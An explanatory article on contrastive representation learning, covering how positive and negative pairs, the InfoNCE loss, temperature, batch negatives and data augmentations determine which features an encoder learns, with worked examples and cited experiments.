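# How the choice of positive and negative pairs shapes what contrastive learning captures

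## What are positive and negative pairs, and how does a model learn from them?

Contrastive learning trains a neural network, called the encoder, to turn data such as photographs, speech or text into lists of numbers that other programs can use. The list the encoder computes for a sample is that sample's representation. Training takes one sample, a second that should have a similar representation, and others that should have different ones. It then adjusts the encoder to bring the first two representations closer together and move the others away from the first. Nobody has to label the data beforehand, but the procedure needs a rule for deciding which samples should have similar representations, and that rule largely determines what the encoder captures.

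The anchor is the sample that the others are compared with. A positive is a sample that the rule treats as similar to the anchor, and a negative is one that it treats as different. These labels can be wrong. If the anchor shows a dog and the rule picks negatives at random, some of the negatives will eventually show dogs too. Researchers call these false negatives.

The usual measure of closeness between two representations is cosine similarity. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the lengths removes their effect, so the encoder cannot improve its score just by producing longer vectors.

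It might seem that positives alone would do. Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun, in *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification*, explained why they generally don't: an encoder that gives every input the same output puts all positive pairs at distance zero, which is a perfect score for a useless encoder. Negatives rule this solution out. (Some later methods prevent the collapse by other means.)

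### The InfoNCE loss

A loss is a score of how badly the encoder is doing, and training consists of changing the encoder to lower it. The standard contrastive loss is InfoNCE, which got its name from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. It amounts to a multiple-choice question: given the anchor, pick out the positive from a set that also holds the negatives. In the form most systems now use, the loss for one anchor is

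$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(s^{+}/\tau)}{\exp(s^{+}/\tau) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(s_k^{-}/\tau)}$$

Here $s^{+}$ is the cosine similarity between the anchor and its positive, $s_k^{-}$ is the similarity between the anchor and the $k$-th of $K$ negatives, and $\tau$ is a number called the temperature. The exponential makes every score positive and stretches the gaps between them. Dividing by the total, an operation called the softmax, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, so the fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the positive. The negative logarithm converts a share of 1 into a loss of 0 and a tiny share into a large loss. Training averages this loss over the anchors in a batch, the group of samples processed in one step, and adjusts the encoder's weights to lower the average.

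Suppose the anchor is a photo of a dog and the positive is a recoloured crop of the same photo. One of the four negatives happens to show another dog.

| Sample | Similarity to anchor | Exponential at τ = 1 | Share at τ = 1 | Share at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (same photo) | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Negative: another dog | 0.8 | 2.23 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Negative: bicycle | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.0002 |
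| Negative: teapot | 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.0001 |
| Negative: ship | -0.1 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.00003 |

At temperature 1 the loss is -log 0.32, or about 1.14. Giving all five samples equal probability would yield a loss of log 5, or about 1.61, so this encoder does only a little better than chance.

*Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) derives how training changes these similarities by differentiating the loss. If the similarity of a negative rises by a small amount, the loss rises by that amount times the negative's share, divided by the temperature. Training therefore pushes each negative away in proportion to its share: 0.29 for the other dog, 0.14 for the bicycle, 0.13 for the teapot and 0.12 for the ship. It pulls the positive closer with a strength equal to their sum, 0.68.

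So the second dog is pushed away from the anchor twice as strongly as the bicycle, because the formula depends only on similarities and the second dog is the negative most similar to the anchor. Negatives close to the anchor are called hard negatives, so the second dog is both a hard negative and a false negative.

A temperature of 1 keeps the arithmetic simple but works poorly in practice. Cosine similarity only ranges from -1 to 1, so even with the positive at 1 and all four negatives at -1, the positive's share would be only 0.65. Dividing the similarities by a small temperature widens their range. Among text models, *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) uses a temperature of 0.02, and *SciTBERT* (2026), a family of language models for scientific writing, uses 0.01.

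The drawback of a low temperature is that the nearest negatives receive nearly all of the push. In the example, the other dog receives a little over 42% of the total push on negatives at temperature 1, and 99.9% at temperature 0.1. Wang and Liu examined both extremes. As the temperature approaches zero, only the closest negative matters, and a model trained on this limiting version of the loss learned nothing useful. As the temperature grows without bound, every negative gets the same push however close it is, and results on later tasks were clearly worse than with the ordinary loss. Between these extremes, there is a trade-off between spreading representations evenly and keeping similar images together. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a temperature of 0.07 spread the representations evenly, while 0.2 left similar images in clusters.

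### Where the pairs come from

For images, the most common positive is a second version of the same picture. SimCLR, introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020), makes two versions of each training photo by randomly cropping it twice, distorting the colours and blurring the results. These random changes are called augmentations, and the two versions form a positive pair. MoCo, introduced a few months earlier in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019), forms its positives in much the same way.

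Positive pairs can also come from recordings, because what comes next in a recording is usually related to what came before. Van den Oord and colleagues summarised a stretch of speech up to a given moment and used the next 12 steps, each 10 milliseconds long, as positives. Other pairs already exist, such as images and their captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with their accompanying text from the internet. They used these to train CLIP, whose image encoder and text encoder learn together to place an image and its caption close to each other. Search systems similarly pair a query with a document that answers it. *A Survey on Data Curation for Visual Contrastive Learning* (Desai, Ghose and Chakraborty, 2025) lists other options, including pairing two photos that people gave the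 same label, or two satellite images of one place taken at different times.

Negatives are usually chosen with much less thought. Fetching and encoding thousands of them for every anchor would take a lot of computation, so most systems use the other anchors' positives in the same batch as negatives. These in-batch negatives add almost no computation because the encoder has to process those samples anyway. In SimCLR, a batch of N photos yields 2N augmented versions. Each version has one positive and 2(N - 1) negatives, which comes to 16,382 negatives at the largest batch size of 8,192. CLIP used batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs and compared every image with every caption, giving 32,768 correct pairings and more than a billion wrong ones per step. Its loss trains the model to pick the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption.

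Batch size therefore sets the number of negatives. However, *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on finding people in images from written descriptions, explains that when several processors share the work, each normally has access only to its own part of the batch. Adding processors then speeds up training without adding negatives, unless they also exchange representations.

The makeup of the batch matters as well as its size. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) fills each batch from a single training task, so the in-batch negatives for a code-search query are other code-search targets. It also drops a negative from the sum if its query or target exactly duplicates the anchor's. With random batches, the risk of false negatives grows with batch size and is higher in narrow subject areas (*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, 2026). *Giga-Embeddings* uses in-batch negatives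 only in its first stage of training, then replaces them with explicitly specified groups of eight candidates.

MoCo avoids the limit on batch size by storing representations from recent batches in a queue and using them as negatives. At each step it adds the newest batch and discards the oldest. The problem is that the encoder keeps changing, so the stored representations come from older versions of it. He and colleagues addressed this by encoding the stored samples with a second copy of the encoder that changes slowly. At each step the copy keeps 99.9% of its old weights and takes 0.1% from the main encoder. A copy that kept only 90% worked much worse. They also tested a memory bank, an earlier design that stores one representation for every sample in the dataset, which scored 2.6 percentage points below MoCo on image classification. All three approaches (in-batch negatives, memory bank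 and queue) improved with more negatives.

In the same experiments, a model solved the task in an unintended way. Its encoder used batch normalisation, which rescales each sample's values using the average and spread of the samples processed alongside it. The loss dropped easily, but the representations were poor. He and colleagues suspected that the model could identify an anchor's positive from traces left by the batch statistics the two shared. Shuffling samples between processors, so that the two no longer shared those statistics, fixed the problem.

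### Linear probes

An encoder can achieve a low loss by finding its positives without learning anything useful. When Chen and colleagues used only one kind of augmentation at a time, the model identified positives almost perfectly, but its representations were still bad. Researchers therefore test the representations separately, usually with a linear probe.

To test what an encoder has learned, researchers freeze it so that it stops learning, then compute representations for a set of labelled samples. They train a simple classifier on those representations, one that only takes a weighted sum of their numbers for each class. If the classifier does well on new samples, the representations must already have contained the information needed to tell the classes apart, in a form that is easy to extract. In this test, SimCLR reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes,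 which matched a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) trained directly on the labels. During training, SimCLR applies the loss to the output of a small extra network on top of the encoder. It then discards that network, and the test uses the encoder's own output, which gives better results.

A low probe score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a linear probe can miss some information that a representation contains. When van den Oord and colleagues tested whether their speech representations could identify 41 speech sounds, a linear probe was right 64.6% of the time. Adding one hidden layer to the classifier raised this to 72.5%, close to the 74.6% of a network trained on the labels from the start. Linear probes are still commonly used to compare encoders, for example in *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), a benchmark on spotting attempts to fool face-recognition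 cameras.

### History and present use

Learning from positive and negative pairs goes back at least to 2005, when Chopra and colleagues trained a network on "genuine" pairs of photos of one person and "impostor" pairs of two different people. A year later, the same three researchers published *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping* (Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun, 2006), whose version stops pushing a negative once it is far enough away. In face recognition, *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) used triplets, in which the anchor must be closer to its positive than to its negative by a fixed margin. A separate line of work came from statistics. *Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) fitted models by having them tell real data from artificial noise. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever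 and colleagues, 2013) simplified this into the "negative sampling" of word2vec, which learns word vectors by telling a word's true neighbours from a handful of randomly drawn words. Contrastive predictive coding (van den Oord and colleagues, 2018) adapted noise-contrastive estimation to speech, images, text and simulated 3D environments and gave InfoNCE its name, although Radford and colleagues trace the in-batch form of the loss to a 2016 paper by Kihyuk Sohn. SimCLR followed in 2020 and CLIP in 2021.

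In 2026, contrastive training mostly happens inside larger systems. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (Erol, Evren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction to InfoNCE but still describes it as the standard contrastive objective. Contrastive training is most visible in embedding models, whose representations power document search, recommendation and the retrieval step that finds source material for chatbots. Gemini Embedding 2 puts text, images, audio and video into a shared space, and *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) searches document pages as images.

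The other large use is in language models that take images as well as text, many of which rely on an image encoder trained on image-caption pairs. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared such encoders. Versions of SigLIP 2 took the first six places, and a CLIP encoder came 25th. SigLIP 2 descends from CLIP but replaces the softmax with a separate match-or-no-match decision for each image and caption. It also adds non-contrastive training objectives, as *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes.

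Such mixtures are now common. In *EmbeddingGemma 2*, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) first train their small model almost entirely to copy the representations of Gemini Embedding 2, with a small weight on the contrastive loss. They rely more on contrastive training later.

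## Why do the pairs decide which features are learned?

An encoder lowers the InfoNCE loss by getting better at telling positives from negatives, so an attribute helps only if it separates the two groups. If all the candidates come from the same speaker as the anchor, for example, recognising that speaker doesn't help the encoder find the positive. A short derivation makes this precise by giving a formula for the score that minimises the loss.

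### The best possible score

Let $x$ be the anchor and $y$ a candidate, either the positive or a negative. Let $p(y|x)$ be the probability that the pairing rule produces $y$ as a positive for $x$, and $q(y|x)$ the probability that it produces $y$ as a negative. The model gives each candidate a score $f(x,y)$, which so far has been cosine similarity divided by temperature. For the derivation, we assume $f$ can be any function.

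Now shuffle one positive together with $K$ negatives. If candidate $i$ is the positive, the probability of drawing exactly this set is $p(y_i|x)$ multiplied by $q(y_j|x)$ for every other candidate $j$. The positive is equally likely to be in any position beforehand, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(i) = \frac{p(y_i|x)\prod_{j\neq i} q(y_j|x)}{\sum_{l} p(y_l|x)\prod_{j\neq l} q(y_j|x)} = \frac{r(x,y_i)}{\sum_l r(x,y_l)}, \qquad r(x,y)=\frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)}$$

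Dividing the top and bottom by the product of all the $q$ terms gives the second form. The density ratio $r$ measures how much more often the rule produces $y$ as a positive than as a negative.

Averaged over many such sets, InfoNCE is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these real ones. The model's probabilities are the softmax of its scores, so $\exp f$ has to be proportional to $r$. Taking logarithms gives

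$$f^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)} + c(x)$$

The last term can be any number that depends only on the anchor, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score doesn't change the probabilities. The number of negatives no longer appears in the expression.

Van den Oord and colleagues derived this for negatives sampled at random from the data. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, repeat the derivation for any distribution of negatives, as long as every possible positive could also be drawn as a negative. They also warn that if the negatives are too easy to tell apart from the positives, the model succeeds without learning much.

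Because the free term $c(x)$ can differ between anchors, their scores are not comparable. This matters in *Arrive and Survive* (2026), a paper on training agents to reach goals safely, because each anchor is a situation plus a possible action, and the agent has to compare actions. The method therefore subtracts from each score the logarithm of the anchor's average exponentiated score over the negatives.

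To see what happens to a single attribute, split the candidate $y$ into that attribute, $a$, and everything else, $b$:

$$\frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)} = \frac{p(b|x)}{q(b|x)}\cdot\frac{p(a|b,x)}{q(a|b,x)}$$

If the attribute has the same distribution among positives and negatives, given everything else, the second fraction is 1 and the attribute disappears from the optimal score. The encoder then cannot lower the loss by representing it. The attribute can still matter if only its overall distribution is the same. Suppose half of all positives and half of all negatives are bright photos, but every bright positive was taken outdoors, while the negatives mix brightness and setting freely. Brightness alone does not help identify the positive, but it does when combined with setting.

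Chung, Hsu and colleagues (2019) drew the same conclusion for recordings in *An Unsupervised Autoregressive Model for Speech Representation Learning*. They reasoned that taking negatives from the anchor's own recording should favour speech sounds over speaker identity, then tested this in experiments.

### An example with content and source

Suppose each sample has two independent attributes. Its content takes one of 4 equally likely values, and its source (the recording or person it came from) takes one of 10,000. A positive has the same content and source as the anchor. There are 255 negatives, so a random guess picks the positive 1 time in 256, or 0.4%.

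A model that only recognises content can discard the candidates with the wrong content and guess among the rest. If $X$ negatives happen to match, it is right with probability $1/(1+X)$. Averaging over the possible values of $X$, which follows a binomial distribution, gives

$$E\left[\frac{1}{1+X}\right] = \frac{1-(1-m)^{256}}{256\,m}$$

where $m$ is the probability that a negative matches. For content, $m$ is 1/4 and the result is 1.6%. For source, $m$ is 1/10,000 and the result is 98.7%. The other rows below repeat the calculation for negatives chosen to share one of the attributes with the anchor.

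| Negatives | Content alone | Source alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.6% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| All share the anchor's source | 1.6% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| All share the anchor's content | 0.4% | 98.7% | 98.7% |

With random negatives, an encoder that ignores content does almost as well as a perfect one. This is a problem if the content is the words in a recording and the source is the speaker. When the negatives come from the same source as the positive, recognising the source does no better than chance, and only content helps. The task also becomes much harder. Even a perfect model is right only 1.6% of the time, because about 64 of the 255 negatives are indistinguishable from the positive. Low accuracy on the contrastive task is therefore not by itself a sign of bad training.

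The same reasoning applies to any attribute. The outcome depends on whether positives and negatives share that attribute with the anchor, where "no" means that they match the anchor only as often as random samples would.

| Do positives share it? | Do negatives share it? | What the loss rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Representing the attribute, so that a match raises the score |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing, since the attribute cancels |
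| No | No | Nothing, since the attribute cancels |
| No | Yes | Treating a match as evidence against a candidate |

The case in the last row is difficult for an encoder that uses cosine similarity. The encoder would have to give dissimilar representations to samples that share the attribute, but two identical samples always have a similarity of 1. Leaving the attribute out of the representation is usually easier.

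Many real attributes fall between these cases. If attributes are independent, a match on one adds the logarithm of the ratio of its rate among positives to its rate among negatives. In the example with random negatives, that is log 4, or 1.39, for content and log 10,000, or 9.21, for source. False negatives reduce what a match on a wanted attribute adds. Suppose a dataset has ten equally common classes and positives always share the anchor's class. Random negatives share it 10% of the time, so a match in class adds log 10, or 2.30. If a method for picking difficult negatives raises that rate to 50%, a match adds only 0.69, and at 100% it adds nothing.

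### Mutual information

Van den Oord and colleagues also interpreted the loss in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing the anchor narrows down the positive. It is the average of $\log p(y|x)/p(y)$ over positive pairs, where $p(y)$ is the overall distribution of the data. If the negatives are random samples, this equals the average log density ratio. They showed that the mutual information is at least $\log N$ minus the loss, where $N$ is the number of candidates. Lowering the loss therefore raises this lower bound, and many researchers adopted this as the explanation for why contrastive learning works.

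The InfoNCE loss cannot fall below zero, so its lower bound on mutual information can never exceed $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of candidates, however much information the pair shares. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, proved that the estimate is too low even when the true value is within that limit. When the true value is 2 bits, InfoNCE gives at most 1.19 bits with 4 candidates and 1.93 bits with 64.

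The ceiling also affects how much an encoder gains from learning each attribute. In the content-and-source example with random negatives, the mutual information is log 40,000, or 10.60, but with 256 candidates the bound cannot exceed log 256, or 5.55. An encoder that recognises only the source reaches 5.53, so adding content lowers its loss by 0.013. When all the negatives share the anchor's source, learning content lowers the loss by 1.38, about a hundred times as much.

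The number of negatives does not change the optimal score, but it strongly affects how much the loss rewards each part of that score. With 65,536 random candidates instead of 256, six or seven negatives would typically come from the anchor's source. Recognising the source would then no longer be enough to identify the positive, and adding content would lower the loss by about 1.1.

Better estimates of mutual information don't seem to produce better representations either. Ryu and colleagues changed the loss by adding cases in which none of the candidates is a positive. This determines the free term $c(x)$, so the model learns the density ratio itself. Their estimates of mutual information became much more accurate, but when they trained image encoders on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a linear probe scored 65.74% with the new loss and 65.98% with ordinary InfoNCE.

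The interpretation also depends on the negatives being random. If they share the anchor's source, the average log density ratio measures only the information the anchor provides about the positive beyond what their common source provides. In the example, this average is log 4.

### Alignment and uniformity

A geometric description of the loss has held up better. Because cosine similarity ignores length, each representation amounts to a point on a sphere. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, let the number of random negatives $M$ grow without limit. Writing $g$ for the encoder, they proved that the loss minus $\log M$ approaches

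$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,E_{(x,y)}\big[g(x)\cdot g(y)\big] + E_{x}\Big[\log E_{x'}\, e^{\,g(x)\cdot g(x')/\tau}\Big]$$

where $(x,y)$ is a positive pair and $x'$ is a random sample. The first term is lowest when the two members of every positive pair land on the same point, a property called alignment. The second is lowest when the representations spread evenly over the sphere, called uniformity, provided that some encoder can spread them that way.

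Positive pairs control the first term of the loss. To map two versions of a photo to the same point, the encoder has to discard whatever differs between them. The second term then favours spreading samples out by using the differences that remain between photos. This penalizes encoders that keep only a coarse category, since they would map all the samples in that category to the same point.

Wang and Isola measured both properties. For alignment, they raised the distance between the two representations in each positive pair to a chosen power and took the average. For uniformity, they used the logarithm of the average of $\exp(-t\,d^2)$ over random pairs, where $d$ is the distance between two representations and $t$ is a positive constant. Both measurements correlated closely with performance on later tasks. Training on them instead of the contrastive loss worked about as well, and sometimes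 better.

The two goals conflict in practice. If the encoder sends every augmented version of a photo to the same point, a dataset with a limited number of photos produces a limited number of points, which cannot cover a sphere evenly.

The two terms also don't determine which samples should be neighbours. In the content-and-source example, a perfectly aligned encoder places the 40,000 combinations of content and source at up to 40,000 points. Since all combinations are equally common, shuffling them among those points doesn't change the loss. One arrangement might group samples with the same content, so that a linear probe could easily recover the content, while another might scatter them over the whole sphere. Both have the same loss, so the loss alone can't explain a good probe result.

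### Negatives pushed too far apart in small batches

Wang and Isola's result assumes unlimited negatives. In *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) worked out how small batches change the result. If one batch held all $n$ training samples, the best encoder would give every positive pair a similarity of 1 and every negative pair a similarity of $-1/(n-1)$. Four samples, for instance, would sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, with a similarity of $-1/3$ between any two.

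If the four samples are split into two fixed batches of two, each sample has a single negative. The loss is lowest when the two samples in a batch point in opposite directions, with a similarity of -1. Training never compares samples from different batches, so a sample from one batch can land on the same point as a sample from the other. The average similarity between different samples is still -1/3, but some pairs are much further apart than in the full-batch solution and others may be much closer. Lee and colleagues call this excessive separation. They proved that the variance of the negative similarities grows as fixed batches shrink, and that the push on each negative pair is stronger in a smaller batch.

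Fixed batches are an extreme assumption, since training normally reshuffles the data. Lee and colleagues still saw the effect, though it was smaller, when they trained SimCLR on CIFAR-100 with random batches. The variance of the negative similarities was 0.1649 with batches of 32 and 0.1396 with batches of 512. When they added a penalty that pulls every negative similarity towards $-1/(n-1)$, the variance at batch size 32 fell to 0.1008 and classification accuracy improved, most with small batches.

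Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of the variance the penalty removes may reflect real structure in the data. The penalty sets the same target for two photos of dogs as for a photo of a dog and a photo of a ship.

### What the formula leaves open

The derivation assumed that the score could be any function, but real systems restrict it. Dai and Du describe SimCLR and CLIP as requiring the log density ratio to be an inner product of two representations, up to a constant for each anchor. Part of the benefit of contrastive learning comes from that restriction. According to *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023), the loss encourages similar representations for an anchor and its positive only if the function that compares them is not too flexible. Otherwise, that function could learn what the encoder is supposed to learn. *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance*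 (2026) notes that a simple similarity function makes features easy to extract, but that it remains unclear how to keep the function simple while fitting every possible distribution of positives.

Limited dimensions are another restriction. The full-batch solution of Lee and colleagues needs at least $n-1$ dimensions, or 49,999 for a dataset of 50,000 images. Encoders usually have a few hundred or a few thousand, so they can only approximate the optimal score, and the formula doesn't determine which attributes they will leave out.

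It also describes the end point of perfect training, but an optimiser may favour simple features along the way or fail altogether. Ryu and colleagues tried another loss that in theory leads to the same density ratio, but its probe accuracy was 4.33%, compared with 65.98% for InfoNCE. They suspect that the optimiser caused the gap.

Finally, an attribute can remain in the representation even when encoding it doesn't lower the loss. Suppose every candidate shares the anchor's source, and the encoder uses one part of the vector for source and another for content. The source part adds the same amount to every similarity, so it cancels in the softmax. Its only drawback is that it takes up some of the vector's fixed length, which shrinks the differences in content just as a higher temperature would. Cosine similarity penalises an attribute that varies within positive pairs much more, because encoding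 it moves the positives apart, even though both attributes are irrelevant under the formula.

*The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) analyses this difference mathematically. In its setting, positives share one part of the underlying data and vary in the rest. With random negatives, an encoder can lower its loss by shrinking the part that varies, which distorts the distances between samples. If the negatives also match on the shared part, encoders that preserve all the distances become optimal, but so do others, including some that scramble the shared part. Such negatives therefore remove the reward for representing the shared part but do not determine whether the encoder keeps it.

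They tested this on artificial data made by applying one of five transformations to three known coordinates. When positives varied in every coordinate, a general-purpose network recovered the coordinates almost perfectly, with a linear fit explaining at least 99% of their variation. Fixing one coordinate within positive pairs reduced the explained variation to between 5% and 25% for four of the transformations and 72% for the fifth. With negatives that shared the fixed coordinate, it was between 60% and 65% for all five, which was an improvement for every transformation except the fifth.

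Changing the network helped more. With ordinary random negatives, encoders designed to undo the transformation reached 88% or higher on the four transformations for which such a design was possible. Designing them requires knowing how the data were generated, which people rarely know outside the laboratory. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10 photos, where a convolutional network, whose structure suits images, beat a plain network under every set of augmentations. Its lead grew when Zaliaduonis and colleagues removed random cropping.

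## What does the choice of positive pairs keep, and what does it discard?

Suppose the pairing rule makes a positive pair by randomly recolouring a photo of a red car twice, so that the anchor comes out blue and its positive green. Encoding colour would move their representations apart and raise the loss. The encoder therefore does best if it gives both versions the same representation whatever their colour, a property called invariance.

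With any augmentation, the loss likewise rewards the encoder for ignoring what the augmentation changes. The encoder can use anything left unchanged to identify the positive, including the shape of the car but also the street behind it and the sticker on its door.

### Cropping and colour distortion

When Chen and colleagues developed SimCLR in 2020, they tested augmentations singly and in pairs. ImageNet photos differ in size, so they had to crop and resize all of them. To separate the effect of the other augmentations from that of cropping, they cropped each photo first and then applied the augmentation under test to only one of its two versions. Single augmentations gave poor representations, but the combination of random cropping and colour distortion stood out.

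Chen and colleagues suspected that cropping alone leaves a shortcut, meaning a feature that solves the contrastive task but is of little use for anything else. Two crops of one photo usually have similar colours. When they plotted histograms of pixel intensity for different crops of two photos, the histograms alone were enough to tell the photos apart. An encoder could therefore find the positive by summarising colours, without recognising any object.

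Raising the strength of colour distortion from 1/8 to 1 increased SimCLR's linear probe accuracy on ImageNet from 59.6% to 63.2%, and adding blur brought it to 64.5%. The same changes lowered the accuracy of a network trained on labels from 77.0% to 75.7%, and then to 75.4%. This difference makes sense if colour is a shortcut for matching crops. Colour alone rarely identifies a labelled class, since most classes contain objects of many colours, but it can match two crops of one photo unless the augmentation disturbs it.

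A later experiment shows that cropping can do badly by itself. Alkhalefi, Leontidis and Zhong (2025), in *The Impact of Semantic Pairs on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, trained SimCLR on about 29,000 ImageNet photos and tested it on STL-10, a set of photos in ten classes. It scored 81.76% with the full set of augmentations but 24.25% with only random cropping.

### How much should a positive pair share?

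If sharing too much leaves shortcuts, it's tempting to make the two versions as different as possible. At some point, though, they no longer share what a later task needs. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, proposed a rule for finding the balance, which they called the InfoMin principle. Let $x$ be the original sample, $v_1$ and $v_2$ the two versions, and $y$ the label that the later task has to predict. Writing $I$ for mutual information, the best versions solve

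$$\min_{v_1,v_2} I(v_1;v_2)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(v_1;y)=I(v_2;y)=I(x;y)$$

The two versions of an input in a positive pair must each keep all of the original's information about the label, and they should share nothing else. Tian and colleagues proved that such versions lead to an optimal representation, assuming the encoder keeps exactly the information they share. That is a strong assumption, since the loss does not force an encoder to drop all irrelevant information.

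The principle predicts that as the shared information falls, accuracy should first rise and then drop. Tian and colleagues tested this by cutting pairs of 64-by-64-pixel patches from high-resolution photos and increasing the offset between them from 64 to 384 pixels in each direction. Accuracy on STL-10 and CIFAR-10 peaked at an offset of 128 pixels. They found similar peaks on ImageNet when they varied the strength of colour distortion and the minimum crop size. *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* (2020) also reports that versions sharing too much or too little information give poor representations.

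A stronger set of augmentations chosen on this basis reached 73.0% on ImageNet, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR with the same ResNet-50 encoder. (SimCLR's 76.5% came from a larger encoder.)

The kind of information that positive pairs share matters as well as the amount. Tian and colleagues showed this with videos of a handwritten digit moving across a background photo. The anchor was a series of frames, and the positive was an image that shared only one attribute with a later frame. They then trained linear probes on the learned representation for three tasks.

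| Attribute shared by the pair | Digit errors | Background errors | Error in locating the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 pixels |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 pixels |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 pixels |
| None (trained on labels) | 3.4% | 45.3% | 0.93 pixels |

The digit and background classification tasks each had ten classes, so guessing would be wrong 90% of the time. An encoder whose positives shared only the background classified digits barely better than chance, and one whose positives shared only the digit did barely better than chance on backgrounds. When positives shared only position, the representation still kept some information about the digit, so an encoder doesn't always discard everything that varies between positives.

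Applying the InfoMin rule fully requires knowing the task. Tian and colleagues trained a network to transform each image's colours so that one colour channel shared as little information as possible with the other two. Without labels, the network usually removed too much shared information, and results varied a lot between runs. Adding labels for 5,000 of the 105,000 images fixed this. On RGB images from STL-10, accuracy was 81.5% with the original colours, 82.4% with the network trained without labels and 86.0% with the network trained with some labels. However, a standard formula that separates brightness from colour gave 86.6%.

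### The content-style theorem

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, worked out exactly what an ideal encoder keeps. They describe each sample as the output of a function $f(c,s)$. The content $c$ consists of the underlying factors that augmentation never changes, and the style $s$ consists of those it can change. These names depend only on the augmentation. If it never alters the background of a photo, the background is content.

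Their theorem concerns an encoder $g$ that minimises

$$E\,\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde x)\rVert^2 - H(g(x))$$

where $x$ and $\tilde x$ are a positive pair. The first term measures how far apart the pair lands. The second, $H$, is the entropy, which is highest when the representations spread evenly over the available space. With unlimited negatives, InfoNCE combines the same two goals of alignment and spread. The theorem also needs several assumptions:

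- The function $f$ is smooth and invertible, so the sample determines its factors exactly.
- The factors are continuous, and their probability density is positive almost everywhere.
- Content is identical within every positive pair.
- Every style factor has some chance of changing, and when it does, it can take any value in some range around its old one.
- The representation has as many dimensions as there are content factors.

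Under these conditions, the representation is an invertible function of the content $c$ alone, so it contains all of the content and none of the style. The proof starts with an encoder that extracts the content and rescales it to fill the space evenly. This encoder gives both members of each pair the same representation, and its output has the highest possible entropy, so any optimal encoder must achieve both. If an encoder's output depended on a style factor anywhere, changing that factor would separate some positive pairs. If it mapped different contents to the same point, it would violate other conditions that the proof derives from an even spread.

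An encoder that discards style can still reveal a lot about style if the content predicts it. In a simulation with five content factors and five style factors, the representation explained 100% of the variation in content and 7% of the variation in style when the two were independent, compared with 99% and 80% when content influenced style.

What the representation keeps also depends on its number of dimensions. When it had fewer dimensions than there were content factors, it held only a mixture of those factors. When it had more, the encoder used the spare dimensions for style, because that raised the entropy. Nobody knows how many content factors real photos have, which weakens the guarantee that the encoder will discard style.

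To test real augmentations, von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered images of seven kinds of object under a coloured spotlight. They knew the factors that generated each image, so they could check which ones the representation contained. The table shows classification accuracy for the object and the share of variation explained for the other factors.

| Augmentation | Object class | Object position | Spotlight position | Background colour |
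|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

With small crops alone, the encoder learned the background colour perfectly but identified the object no better than guessing among seven classes. Adding colour distortion removed the colour shortcut and made the object's class fully recoverable, which supports Chen and colleagues' explanation.

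The theorem doesn't explain the middle row. Cropping doesn't change an object's class, so the class should count as content and remain in the representation. When von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered new images with changed factors instead of augmenting the old ones, the class was always recoverable. They suggest that augmentations break the theorem's assumptions by changing several factors together or by producing images that the renderer couldn't make. Training also has only finite data and may not reach the best solution.

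### Tasks that need what the augmentation removes

Invariance to colour helps a model recognise cars but makes it harder to tell red cars from yellow ones. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured this kind of harm using rotation instead of colour. They trained MoCo on 100 ImageNet classes with and without random rotations, then tested how well linear probes could predict the object class and the rotation angle from the representations.

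| Training | Angle (4 options) | Object (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| MoCo with rotation | 43.3% | 79.4% |
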